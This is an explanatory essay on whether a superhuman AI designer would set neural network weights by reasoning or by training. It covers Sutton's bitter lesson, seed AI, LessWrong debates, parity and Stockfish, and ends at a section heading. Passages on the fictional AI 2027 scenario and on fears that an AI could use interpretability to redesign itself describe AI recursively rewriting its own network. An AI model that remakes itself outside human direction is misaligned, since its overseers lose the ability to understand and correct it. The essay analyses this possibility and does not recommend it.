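# The bitter-lesson argument against hand-designed neural network weights, applied to superhuman designers

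## The claim and what it denies

The bitter-lesson argument against hand-designed weights concerns how advanced AI systems would improve themselves. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. Engineers get these numbers by training, a procedure that adjusts the weights little by little until the network's output fits a large body of data. According to the argument, training will remain the best method even for a superhuman designer, meaning an AI better than any human at understanding and engineering neural networks. Such an AI could try to work out better weights by reasoning and write them in directly, but the argument is that it would train instead, because training would produce better results for the same amount of computation.

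The argument takes its name from *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton claimed that general methods that use more computation end up beating methods that rely on human knowledge built in by hand. It is directed against an older picture of self-improving AI, in which a program reads its own code, finds the flaws and rewrites itself. The difference matters because an AI that can improve itself by thought alone needs little more than time to think, whereas an AI that has to train needs chips, data and, for the largest models, months for each round of training.

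### A network with four weights

A very small network is enough to introduce the terms. Its job is to give the size of a number without its sign, so that an input of 2 gives 2 and an input of −2 also gives 2. It has two inner units. Each multiplies the input x by a weight and passes the result on only if it is above zero. The output multiplies each unit's result by a further weight and adds the two:

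output = v₁ · max(0, w₁x) + v₂ · max(0, w₂x)

Someone who knows the task can work out the four weights by reasoning, and weights chosen this way are called hand-set. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Setting v₁ = v₂ = 1 then makes the output correct for every number.

Gradient-based training finds the same weights without anyone having to work them out. Suppose w₁, v₁ and v₂ start at 0.5 and w₂ at −0.5, and the first example is x = 2, with 2 as the right answer. The first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the network outputs 0.5. The squared error is (0.5 − 2)² = 2.25. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight rises. Together, the slopes are called the gradient. The slope is −3 for w₁ and v₁, and 0 for the other two weights because the second unit outputs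 0 on this example. Training changes each weight by a small fraction of its slope, here a tenth, in the opposite direction. So w₁ and v₁ rise to 0.8, the output rises to 1.28 and the error falls to about 0.52. An example with x = −2 does the same for the second unit, and after more such steps the four weights settle at the values that the person wrote down. This kind of training is a local form of search, where search means finding a solution by trying candidates and scoring them.

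The training recipe is everything that people choose before and around those steps: the architecture (two units, wired in this way), the starting weights, the data, the objective (squared error), the optimiser (the rule for taking a step) and settings such as the one-tenth. The recipe matters even in this example. If all four weights had started at zero, every slope would have been zero and no weight would ever have moved.

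The simplest networks also have a closed-form solution, which is a formula that gives the best weights directly from statistics of the data. For example, if the output is just w · x, the best w is the sum of x · y over the data, where y is the right answer, divided by the sum of x².

Suppose the owner wants the finished network to output 0 for negative inputs. One way is fine-tuning, which means more gradient-based training with new examples, such as −2 paired with 0. The other is weight editing, which here means setting v₂ to 0. The edit needs no data, but the editor has to know what the second unit does. Interpretability is the field that tries to find this out, by studying what computations a network's weights carry out.

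A network with four weights takes a minute to interpret, though even here the weights are not unique (w₁ = 2 with v₁ = 0.5 computes the same thing). Large language models have billions of weights, and nobody assigned any of them a purpose. Researchers can now explain some of what happens inside these models, but Barez (2026) observes in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that their methods rarely connect that understanding to action. The dispute over superhuman designers is about whether an AI could close this gap and whether doing so would be worthwhile.

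### Seed AI

Yampolskiy (2015) notes in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that the hope for self-improving programs is as old as computer science. The version relevant here is the idea of seed AI, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, developed in the 2000s. A seed AI understands the purpose and structure of its own source code and can overhaul that code while keeping its original goals. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI has to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. This looks like any other programming task, but if the AI's own memory runs on the old algorithm, it can swap in the new one and then face the next task with a better mind.

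Yudkowsky compared the effect to compound interest. If a fixed outside force improves a system at a steady rate m, its ability grows as m · t. If the system's own ability drives the improvement, the rate is m times the current ability, and growth is exponential, as e^(mt). The general term is recursive self-improvement. LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate, has a wiki entry called *Recursive Self-Improvement* that defines it as improving one's own ability to make self-improvements. The entry already noted that this would be harder for architectures not designed for it, including neural networks.

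Neural networks then became the way to build AI. So8res (2022), in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, interprets Yudkowsky as having considered seed AI a top guess before the deep learning revolution, though he wasn't especially sure of it. The term "recursive self-improvement" has since changed meaning. The programmer Simon Willison uses it in 2026 for AI systems that help train their successors, and a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, opens with systems that revise their outputs, adapt the software around them, train on data they generate and carry out AI research. None of these requires an AI to choose its own weights by reasoning.

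### Sutton's reason and Sutton's advice

Sutton attributes the bitter lesson to the falling cost of computation. He argues that researchers tend to work as if the computation available to them were constant, in which case adding human knowledge of the problem is one of the few ways to do better. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, much more computation becomes available. Methods that can use it overtake those full of human knowledge, which the knowledge has often complicated in ways that make extra computation harder to use. Sutton draws this pattern from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, where built-in knowledge helped at first, progress then leveled off, and the breakthrough came from search and learning on a larger scale.

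He also gives a reason that doesn't depend on prices. He says the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" because they reflect a complex world, so the details to put in would be endless. He concludes that designers should build in only what he calls meta-methods, procedures that can find and capture this complexity. He wants agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

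Sutton was writing about human researchers and their knowledge of particular subjects. His essay does not discuss AIs that design AIs, or anyone setting a network's weights one by one. His economic reason only partly applies to a superhuman designer, because an AI's reasoning, unlike human insight, is itself a use of computation. Cheaper computation therefore helps an AI that reasons about weights as well as one that trains networks. The point about complexity applies better. A capable network's weights hold an enormous amount of detail about the world, and a designer writing them by hand has to get each piece of that detail from somewhere and put it in the right place.

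### The extension to AI designers

People took this step in a 2023 discussion on LessWrong. DragonGod, a pseudonymous student of theoretical computer science, opened it on 6 April with a post titled *Is "Recursive Self-Improvement" Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* and answered "largely no". DragonGod argued that the best models come from a process that resembles search. Nobody designed them, and they lack the neat modules of good software, so an AI that inspected its own weights would find little it could repair the way a programmer repairs code. DragonGod accepted that AI systems might well help to build better successors, but argued that each round would require another expensive training run.

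DragonGod cited Sutton for a slightly different purpose, to support the view that self-improvement would yield modest gains even where it was feasible. DragonGod admitted having no technical understanding of machine learning, and granted that a sufficiently advanced AI might one day take its own mind apart and reorganise it, but thought this would happen too late to matter. The post contains no experiments, and its value lies in the objections it drew.

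One commenter thought that AIs could become very good at predicting what an edit to a model's weights would do, in the way that they had become good at predicting how proteins fold. From there, building circuits that add a new reasoning ability seemed at least possible. A reply called this fanciful. To know which way each weight should move, one has to run the gradient computation or something equivalent to it, and one needs feedback from data on whether the result is any good. The first commenter answered that predicting a protein's shape without simulating the physics sounds just as fanciful, and that people already steer networks by intervening inside them. (The example given, an agent that solves mazes, involved adding a vector to the network's intermediate signals, which leaves the weights alone.)

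The protein comparison supports both sides. It is a real case of a prediction that takes little compute replacing a computation that takes much more. But the systems that predict protein structure are neural networks, and they learned to do so through gradient-based training on structures that laboratories had already worked out. An AI that learned to predict the effects of weight edits in the same way would need a large collection of edits and their results, as well as its own training run. A weight generator (or hypernetwork), which outputs another network's weights in one pass, also needs training data and a training run. Both approaches move training to an earlier stage, which may be worth the compute if the trained network is used many times.

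Another commenter accepted that predicting edits might work, but thought that fine-tuning the model, or giving it a suitable tool and training it to use the tool, would probably produce the desired behaviour with less computation. This commenter accepted that there may well be more efficient ways of doing what deep learning does, but took the central point of the bitter lesson to be that when computers cannot yet do something that humans can, making the network bigger works better than thinking hard about the right approach. *Fine-Tuning Done Right in Model Editing* later strengthened the case for fine-tuning by tracing its poor reputation as an editing method to a faulty set-up, in which researchers trained on one correction to completion before moving on to the next.

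Another objection was that the dispute should have been about source code rather than weights. On this view, weights are like compiled code, which programmers never edit. The source code defines the architecture, gathers the data, runs the training and deploys the network, and an AI could rewrite all of it, though most of that code is the training recipe. The analogy is imperfect, because a compiler adds nothing of substance to a program, whereas most of what a trained network encodes comes from the data and isn't in the source code. Another participant made the related point that seed AI depended on being able to improve fairly simple code without touching a complicated body of knowledge, but a neural network's weights mix the two. DragonGod replied that better source code would not help much, because no improvement in algorithms would stop returns to computation from diminishing. Someone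 responded that human brains learn from far less data and use far less energy, so some design must allow large gains.

### Four claims under one name

Someone who invokes the bitter lesson against hand-set weights may mean any of these:

- No designer, however able, could set the weights of a whole capable network by hand.
- A designer could do it, but at a higher cost than training a network of the same ability.
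- Hand-setting pays for some parts of a network and not for the rest.
- Understanding what goes on inside a network is of no use in making a better one.

The claim of impossibility is stronger than the argument needs, and it is hard to defend. The weights of a trained model are a finite list of numbers, so a good list exists and anyone could type it in. The claim has to be that no designer could find such a list by reasoning, and Sutton offers no proof of that. DragonGod remarked that, as far as they knew, nobody could write an accurate program for recognising handwritten digits without machine learning. This is evidence about human programmers, and it counts for less against a superhuman designer, whose abilities by definition exceed theirs.

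The core of the argument is a claim about how much computation design takes compared with training. A single impressive hand-set network would not refute it, but a designer that reached the same ability with less total computation, including its own thinking, would. This test depends on what counts as training. A designer that ran through the data in its head and scored one candidate after another would still be training. But if every calculation that ends in good weights counts as training, the claim is true by definition and has no predictive value. A closed-form solution is a genuine alternative because it tries no candidates, and so is reasoning from an understanding of what each part of the network should do. The comparison also depends on how many networks use the same insight. An insight that takes more computation than one training run could still save computation overall if it were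 used for a thousand networks.

Someone can hold that training is more efficient for a network as a whole and still expect setting weights by hand to be worthwhile for certain parts. The usual example is arithmetic, which came up in the debate over *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide*. The post raised the fear that an AI able to read neural networks would use the skill to redesign itself. Researchers had trained a small network to do modular addition (addition that wraps around, like hours on a clock) and then worked out its roundabout method, which a programmer who understood it could replace with a few lines of code. The post compared training to evolution, which never produced steel bones because no series of small, useful changes leads to them, whereas a designer does not need such a path. The main critic in the thread agreed about arithmetic but thought it a special case, because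 it is a closed skill with nothing left to learn, while perception and planning rely on a vast number of associations that have to come from experience. Neither side had measured how much of thinking resembles arithmetic, and the dispute depends partly on this.

None of this implies that understanding is useless. Sutton himself advises building better methods of discovery, which requires understanding learning. Gradient-based training was itself a human design. In the network with four weights, knowing why a start at zero fails helps more than any amount of extra computation spent on that start. *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a LessWrong write-up of a hackathon project, gives a small practical example. The author had split a model's weights into components and was fine-tuning only the strength of 16 of them, chosen for a task that concerned German. According to automatically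 generated labels, 14 of the 16 related to foreign languages in general. When the author switched to the single component whose label mentioned only German, performance improved immediately. The author still relied on training, but looking inside the model improved the result, though one exploratory project cannot show how large such gains are in general.

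## What theory says about designing without training

Someone designing a capable network can't work out most of its contents by reasoning alone. For example, nothing in the theory of neural networks implies that tyres are usually black. The fact also has exceptions, since some tyres come in other colours and a muddy black tyre looks brown. An AI that deals with the world needs an enormous number of facts like this. A programmer can write them all into the source code, but the code then becomes about as long and unreadable as the weights of a large network. The alternative is to write an algorithm that learns them from data.

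### How many facts fit in a network

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information a network can store. They trained language models on invented biographies containing a known amount of information, then tested how much the models could recall. The limit was about 2 bits per weight, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, used random strings, which contain no patterns, so a model could retain them only by memorising them. They found a limit of about 3.6 bits per weight.

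A model with 8 billion weights, which is small for a language model, could therefore hold between 16 and 29 billion bits, or 2 to 3.6 gigabytes. These are upper limits, and a model trained on ordinary text also needs room for grammar and skills. But if 16 billion bits were used only for simple facts, at 10 bits each (enough to pick one answer out of about 1,000), the model would hold 1.6 billion facts. A designer writing one fact per second would finish in about 50 years, and a thousand copies working in parallel would finish in less than three weeks.

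So a superhuman designer could manage the labour of writing the weights, but knowing what to write would be harder. The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that calculating with data cannot add information about the world that the data lacked. The weights therefore can't contain more information about the world than the designer's observations do. A designer that is itself a trained network may already know that tyres are black, but it learned this in training, and writing the fact into a new network only copies it.

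Other things that a model needs follow from a short rule. A table of the products of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 has a million entries of up to 20 bits each, which would fill 10 million weights at 2 bits per weight. The multiplication method taught in school produces the whole table from a few lines of instructions, and a designer can work it out without observing anything. The case for setting weights by hand is much stronger for this kind of content.

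A designer might also store facts more tidily than training does. For example, a chatbot written entirely in Python could have a chess engine, a rhyme checker and a giant list of facts, including that penguins live in Antarctica. Changing that entry to Canada would put penguins in the chatbot's poems about Canada and its guesses about the traditional Canadian diet. This would make the chatbot much easier to control, but it would still need to store just as many facts.

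The information argument sets a minimum for how much content a system needs to predict human text as well as a trained network does. But trained networks are also hard to read because of how they are built. In superposition, for example, the same units serve several unrelated purposes at once. The argument therefore doesn't support the further claim, made by some defenders of neural networks, that the difficulty comes only from what the networks know, so any system that predicted human text equally well would be just as hard to read.

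### Reading the data instead of training on it

Suppose a designer reads the data and sets the weights accordingly. For example, a very simple language model might predict each word from the word before it, using one weight for every pair of words. The designer counts how often each word follows each other word in the text and enters the logarithms of the frequencies as weights. These are the best possible weights for this model, and the designer found them without trying any candidates. The designer has avoided gradient-based training but has still learned from the data, much as a statistician does.

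The important question for the bitter-lesson argument is how much computation this takes. By the usual rule of thumb, running a network on one word takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, and training it on that word takes about six. If the designer is a network the same size as the one it is building, reading the data once takes a third as much computation as training on it once. A designer three times as large would use as much computation to read the data as training would take, and it would still have to set the weights.

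However, gradient-based training wastes compute on repetition that a designer might avoid. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model reached 2 bits per weight only after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and after 100 exposures it stored about half as much. A designer that could read a fact once and write it in the right place would not need those exposures. Training takes six operations per weight for each token, and reading takes two, so a designer the same size as the network could use the compute of 3,000 readings on each fact before it needed more than training does. Whether this kind of design could compete depends on how much compute it would take to find the right place for a billion facts that share the same weights, which nobody knows.

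### An AI that rewrites its own network

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast of AI development, an AI company has 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4, which do AI research at 60 times human speed. In November 2027, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable, though very long, code. The resulting system, Agent-5, is something between a neural network and an ordinary program, and is far better at AI research than any human.

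The scenario sketches how Agent-4 might do this. It runs huge numbers of experiments on tiny networks and builds theories of puzzling effects such as grokking, in which a network that has memorised its examples suddenly starts to get new ones right. It uses these theories to develop efficient, understandable algorithms for tasks such as recognising images or predicting text at the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It then finds which techniques still work on larger networks and uses them to identify the important parts of its own network.

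*AI 2027* gives two reasons why designing an AI without training should produce a better one. One is that gradient-based training makes only small changes that help immediately, so it can get stuck in a local optimum, where no small change helps although a larger one would. *AI 2027* again compares training to evolution, this time using the poorly designed human eye as the example instead of the lack of steel bones.

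The network with four weights can get stuck if both of its units start with a positive input weight, such as w₁ = w₂ = 0.5. Both units then respond only to positive numbers. Training soon gets those right, but for an input of −2 the network outputs 0 and every slope is 0, so the output never changes. Someone who understands the network can fix this by reversing the sign of one weight, but an engineer who doesn't understand it can use more units instead. If 20 units start with random signs, the chance that all of them have the same sign is about 1 in 500,000. In this case, extra computation can replace insight. There may be traps that extra size doesn't remove, but *AI 2027* does not identify one in an existing model.

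The other reason is that language models often learn complicated rules for narrow cases where a general algorithm exists. For instance, they are much worse at arithmetic than a calculator. They can use a calculator as a tool, but each use takes time, and a designer who understood the network could build the calculator into it. This is plausible for arithmetic, and people have already built small adders into networks by hand. The scenario also assumes that more complicated mental operations have general forms that a designer could find and put in place of the narrow rules. That assumption is a guess, because no one has measured how much of thinking resembles arithmetic.

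The information argument doesn't count against Agent-5, because Agent-4 does not start with an empty network. A footnote in *AI 2027* refers to techniques for creating Agent-5 from Agent-4's weights, and training put the facts into those weights. The scenario therefore describes reorganisation after training. The most doubtful step is the readable algorithm that predicts text as well as GPT-2. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights, which at 2 bits each could hold 375 megabytes of facts. A readable version would need to contain whichever of those facts the task depends on, so it could hardly be short.

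### Billions of programmers

A more radical idea is that AIs could write the whole system by hand. This would be a return to good old-fashioned AI, or GOFAI, in which people write programs from explicit rules and symbols. There were never enough human programmers to cover the whole world this way. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview with Sutton, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether the approach might make sense once AI labour is plentiful. Tomas B. raised the question on LessWrong in *Tomas B.'s Shortform*, wondering whether something like three billion philosophers, all writing rules, could do it.

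A former robotics developer argued that they could not, and challenged anyone to write a function that counts the palm trees in a 4K image, which is a grid of about 25 million numbers. The function has to output probabilities, because it isn't always clear what is a palm tree. The developer argued that any function that turns that many numbers into sensible probabilities will itself be a giant mass of numbers, whoever writes it. The developer thought that an army of superintelligent programmers could, at enormous cost, hard-code something like a chatbot, but that it would fail against an opponent who kept inventing situations the programmers had not foreseen. The developer had spent years watching doctoral students struggle to make robots do basic things, and admitted to being unsure whether the argument would still hold for programmers of unlimited number and skill.

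Another participant was preparing to argue the opposite for problems with little data. A network can learn to predict the positions of the planets from 10,000 examples, but Newton's laws do it much better. Robots and AIs that learn on the job often have only a few examples, so hand-written rules might work better than training there. This is a good argument for using laws that are already known, but Newton relied on decades of astronomical records to find his.

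A third view gave up on classical logic, which copes badly with blurred categories, but held that some other kind of mathematics might allow a designer to reason about the parts of a network. For example, a network might have learned to add by means of a bundle of tricks, and have missed a better bundle only because of the order in which it learned things. A designer who noticed could put in the better one. The commenter who proposed this also listed what could make it fail:

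- Each mechanism might affect so many inputs that nobody could change it without doing damage elsewhere.
- The mechanisms might have too many dimensions for anyone to reason about them as mechanisms.
- The method might work and still never be more efficient than training.

Blurred categories alone don't establish any of these. The palm tree argument shows the finished function will be large, but a large function may still have parts a designer can understand and replace.

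The most practical objection in the thread was that anyone with enough AI labour to write a human-level AI by hand could use the same labour to improve deep learning, and would probably get further that way. If so, there is little reason to write an AI by hand, even if it is possible in theory.

### A task that training finds hard

There are tasks on which gradient-based training does very badly and a designer does very well, and the standard example is parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. A designer can write a network for four bits with four threshold units. Each unit adds up the four inputs and outputs 1 if the total reaches its threshold, which is 1 for unit h₁, 2 for h₂, 3 for h₃ and 4 for h₄. The network then combines them:

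output = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄

If the input contains three ones, the units output 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the result is 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 = 1. The same design works for any number of bits, with one unit per bit.

The task becomes difficult when only some of the bits count and the learner isn't told which. Thirty bits have 2³⁰ subsets, or about a billion. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) chose a subset at random and trained a network on examples of its parity. The network had ten inner units for each input bit, enough to represent the right answer for any subset. Accuracy still fell as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable amount of training.

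Local optima don't seem to be the cause. The trouble is that being nearly right earns no credit. If two subsets differ by even one bit, their parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, which is what chance would produce. So the gradient contains almost nothing that could point training towards the right subset. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved a limit on how much it can contain. They considered how far the gradient varies from one possible subset to another, while the network's current weights stay the same. For d bits, the variance is at most

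G² / 2ᵈ

where G measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in its weights. A typical difference is the square root of this, which at 30 bits is G divided by about 33,000. Each extra pair of bits halves it again. Examples are random, so a trainer who wanted to detect such a small difference would have to average over roughly 2³⁰ of them, and could just as well have tried every subset. The bound applies to every architecture, so using a deeper or wider network doesn't get around it.

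A designer who recognises the task as parity can work out the subset directly. Let v₁ be 1 if the first bit counts and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for the others. Each example then gives an equation, in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose there are four bits, and the examples 1100, 0110, 0111 and 1110 have the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0:

v₁ + v₂ = 1

v₂ + v₃ = 1

v₂ + v₃ + v₄ = 1

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives v₄ = 0. Subtracting it from the fourth gives v₁ = 1, because 0 − 1 = 1 in this arithmetic. The first equation then gives v₂ = 0, and the second gives v₃ = 1. So the first and third bits count, and the designer uses the network above with input weights of zero for the other two.

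This method is called Gaussian elimination. Like least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, it uses an understanding of the problem to calculate an answer from the data without trying candidates. For 30 bits, it takes about 30³ = 27,000 steps and about 30 examples, plus one or two in case some repeat what the others show. Even with that understanding, far fewer examples would not be enough, because picking out one subset from 2³⁰ takes 30 bits of information and each label provides at most one.

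Parity is an unusually favourable case for a designer, who knows the exact form of the rule and has error-free labels. Suppose one label in ten is wrong. The chance that 30 examples are all correct is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The designer can still solve random batches of 30, checking each answer against the remaining examples, and expect to succeed after about 24 attempts. With 300 bits, and so 300 examples per batch, the chance that a batch is free of errors falls to about 1 in 50 trillion. Noise therefore makes search necessary again, and for long strings the search is hopeless. Nobody has found an efficient way to learn large noisy parities, and cryptographers have based encryption schemes on this difficulty. Noise removes the designer's advantage over gradient-based training, but it doesn't make training any better at the problem.

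Without noise, gradient-based training can learn parity if somebody builds the network for it. Abbe and Sandon showed in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) that training on small enough batches succeeds in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a power of the number of bits rather than exponentially. The starting weights must be carefully constructed, but whoever constructs them does not need to know which bits count. In an earlier paper, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), they had only believed that something like this was possible. They pointed out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the subset of bits that count from the gradients on a list of random inputs. The gradient on a single example still depends on that example's label, but averaging over many examples hides the subset.

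The 2017 result therefore shows that training fails when the gradients are averaged or slightly inaccurate, as they are in most practical training. Abbe and Sandon's result gives only limited support to the view that training makes design unnecessary, because the small gradient steps that do the learning succeed because a person carefully designed the starting weights.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also tested a milder way of using a designer's knowledge. Each small image contained one straight line, sloping up or down, and a network was trained to determine whether the number of downward lines in a set of images was odd or even. One version trained only on this final answer, and another also received the slope of each line as an intermediate target. As the sets grew larger, the first version stopped making any progress even with 20,000 training steps, while the intermediate targets kept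 the second learning with only 2,500. Gradient-based training set the weights in both versions. The designer recognized that the task had two stages and provided labels for the first.

### When thinking also uses computation

Design looks better on parity than it would on most tasks, where a designer knows less about the rule and the data contain errors. For those tasks, some mixture of thought and training is likely to be best, and the right mixture depends on the resources that thought requires. An AI's thought is computation, which weakens Sutton's economic argument against hand design. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the number of AI researchers would grow in proportion to computation, so their work would no longer fall behind.

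Sutton doubted that this would bring back hand-crafted solutions. He pointed to AlphaZero, a program for Go and other board games, which improved on AlphaGo by learning from its own experience without human knowledge. If that worked so well, he asked, why bring in the expertise of other agents? But when Patel pressed him, he conceded that the bitter lesson was "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and need not apply to the next 70 years. If the lesson only describes a period in which computation grew and the supply of researchers didn't, it predicts little about a period in which both grow. His point about the complexity of the world would still stand.

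A commenter in the thread that Tomas B. started estimated that a machine learning researcher on $1 million a year costs about as much as 30 H100s, the Nvidia chips used for AI. If an insight would take a year to find and save the equivalent of five chips, it isn't worth paying a human to find it, but it would be worth finding if an AI could do the same research on three chips. The commenter therefore expected machine learning to become much more labour-intensive, with many more fiddly special cases. *AI 2027* uses similar reasoning when it has Agent-4 turn to interpretability, since cheap labour favours research that needs a lot of thought and little computation.

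A simple model shows how an AI with a fixed budget might divide it. Let C be the total computation available, and D the part that goes on design, which leaves C − D for training. Design multiplies the value of each unit of training by m(D), with m(0) = 1, so the result is

value = m(D) · (C − D)

The value is highest where its slope with respect to D is zero, which gives

m′(D) / m(D) = 1 / (C − D)

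Here m′(D) is the rate at which the multiplier rises as D increases. The left side is the proportional gain from one more unit of design, and the right side is the proportional loss from one less unit of training. The AI should keep designing until the two are equal.

Suppose, for example, that m(D) = √(1 + D/5), so that more design always raises the multiplier, but each added unit raises it by less. The best amount of design is then D = (C − 10)/3. With a budget of 100, the AI spends 30 on design and 70 on training, and the multiplier is √7, or about 2.65. The result is worth about 185, compared with 100 if it spent everything on training. With a budget of 10 or less, it should do no design.

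The result changes a great deal if the gains from design have a limit. The second case assumes that m(D) = 1 + 2D/(D + 5), which never exceeds 3. The table gives the best amount of design in both cases, calculated from the assumed formulas.

| Total budget | Best design spending if gains never stop | Best design spending if the multiplier can't exceed 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2 (21%) |
| 100 | 30 (30%) | 14 (14%) |
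| 1,000 | 330 (33%) | 53 (5%) |

If the gains from design never stop, design's share of the budget grows towards a third. If the gains have a ceiling, the AI still spends more on design as its budget grows, but design's share shrinks towards zero and nearly everything goes on training. The second case resembles the bitter lesson, even though the designer's labour is as plentiful as computation. The split therefore depends on the shape of m, not just on how plentiful labour is, and nobody has measured that shape for a superhuman designer.

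The model is also biased towards training, because it assigns a value of zero to a designer that spends its whole budget on thought and so has no training to improve. This is wrong for parity and any other task where the designer can write down good weights directly. Adding a term h(D) for the value of weights set by hand, without training, would correct this. In the first example, an AI with a budget of 100 would then give up training only if h(100) exceeded 185. The model also doesn't distinguish between the kinds of design that raise m. Better data, a better optimiser or better starting weights would all count, so an AI could spend a third of its computation on design without setting any finished weights by hand.

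## The historical record of built-in knowledge

Much of Sutton's historical evidence concerns programs into which people built rules, concepts or theories of how humans think. These are only loosely similar to hand-set weights. Chess and computer vision are closer, because the hand-designed part was largely a set of numbers, which engineers later replaced with trained ones.

### Chess evaluation

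A chess program looks ahead by trying moves, then the replies to them, and so on. It can rarely follow a line to the end of the game, so it needs an evaluation function, which gives a position a score. A traditional evaluation function is a weighted sum:

score = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as how many pawns one side is ahead, and each a sets how much that feature counts. A single-layer neural network has the same form, so a programmer who chooses the a's is setting weights by hand.

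Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about 8,000 evaluation features. According to slides from the chip conference Hot Chips, its designers aimed to include every evaluation term from chess books. One table covered rooks, which are stronger on columns with no pawns in the way. If the pawn in front of a rook could capture an enemy pawn, the rook got about half the value of an open column. This rule was critical in the second game of the 1997 match.

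Sutton counts Deep Blue as a victory for massive search because it examined about 200 million positions per second. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who has written about neural networks, replied that it was also a victory for expert knowledge. He guessed, admittedly without evidence, that a self-taught program like AlphaZero built in 1997 would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

Deep Blue's engineers chose most, but not all, of the weights by hand. According to *Deep Thought's eval tuning program*, a developer's description of software for Deep Blue's predecessor, the team was already fitting weights by least squares in 1988. The engineers had included a useful feature, pawn shelter (the pawns that protect a king), but before the 1997 match another automatic tool found that their hand-tuned weights for it were systematically too low. They raised the weights, and there is some evidence that this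 improved Deep Blue's play.

The later history is clearest in Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop and test. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win. According to its release notes, Stockfish 11, the last version with only a hand-written evaluation, was 150 points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero two years earlier. Stockfish was thus still improving quickly when its developers replaced the evaluation, whereas Sutton says that built-in knowledge eventually stops producing gains. But the notes don't separate gains in evaluation from gains in search, so the evaluation itself may have been close to its limit.

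The replacement was NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network first used in shogi, or Japanese chess. Its inputs are mostly the positions of the pieces. A typical move changes only a few of them, so the engine can adjust the network's first layer instead of recalculating it. Developers trained the network on scores that a moderately deep search gave to millions of positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that developers added the new evaluation to the code on 6 August 2020. The new evaluation gained 93 points over the hand-written one in 60,000 fast games, and 89 points in 40,000 games with more time and processor cores.

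Both sides had the same amount of time in these games. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum copy of Stockfish's documentation, says the engine typically examines only half as many positions per second with the network. The network's evaluations were therefore good enough to make up for a large reduction in search.

| Stockfish version | Release | Elo gain | Change to the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | January 2020 | 50 over version 10 | Still hand-written |
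| 12 | September 2020 | About 130 over version 11 | Trained network added |
| 16.1 | February 2024 | Up to 27 over version 16 | Hand-written evaluation gone |
| 18 | January 2026 | Up to 46 over version 17 | New inputs show which pieces are under threat |
| 19 | September 2026 | Up to 44 over version 18 | New inputs describe pairs of pawns |

*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports the gain for version 12, and Stockfish's release notes report the others. These gains are for the whole engine, so they include the effects of changes to the search.

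In July 2023, the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, which made up roughly a quarter of the code. NextChessMove's *Remove classical evaluation* reproduces their explanation. They considered it probably the best evaluation of its kind, but removing it lowered playing strength by only about 2 Elo points. They had kept it partly in the hope that it would suggest further inputs for the network, but this "did not materialize".

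The same forum copy of the documentation puts the old evaluation about 250 points behind the network. A poster in *Comparison between SF 16 NNUE and SF 16 HCE* (2025) pointed out that such comparisons are flawed because the developers had spent years adapting the search to the network. The network also won the tests of August 2020, which are better evidence because the search had until then been developed around the hand-written evaluation.

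### What stayed hand-written in Stockfish

People still write Stockfish's search. It is built around alpha-beta search, which skips a line of play once it's clear that one player would avoid it. Many smaller rules determine which moves get a deeper look. Stockfish's *Releases* page on GitHub describes a change to one such rule, which searches certain moves two steps deeper. The developers lowered a threshold from 2 to 0 and confirmed the change in a test of 26,136 games. The evaluation also regained a hand-written part within days of the 2023 deletion. According to NextChessMove's *Dev Builds » 20230715-0716* (2023), a developer brought back multipliers that adjust the network's output by the number of pawns, and an automatic tuner set four of the seven numbers involved.

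So even the hand-written numbers in Stockfish come partly from trying candidates and scoring them. Experts also tuned the old evaluation through test games after writing it. Stockfish therefore doesn't give a clean comparison of pure reasoning with training, because the old evaluation already depended on a good deal of search over candidate values.

*Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* uses Stockfish as a counterexample to Sutton. Its rival Leela Chess Zero used a large network that had learned chess by playing, and Stockfish overtook it with a network hundreds of times smaller inside a conventional program. This is a fair objection to the idea that the largest network always wins, but it doesn't help the case for hand-set weights, because the small network's weights were also learned. Stockfish also came to depend on Leela for training data. The notes for Stockfish 14 describe training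 on billions of positions that Leela had evaluated, and those for Stockfish 19 describe hundreds of billions.

Meanwhile, people have again built human knowledge into the network's inputs. According to the notes for Stockfish 18, the features that show threats came from a large community effort. People chose to include threats as inputs, and the network learned in training how much each one should count. Version 19 then dropped some of these features as redundant.

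### Hand-designed filters in vision

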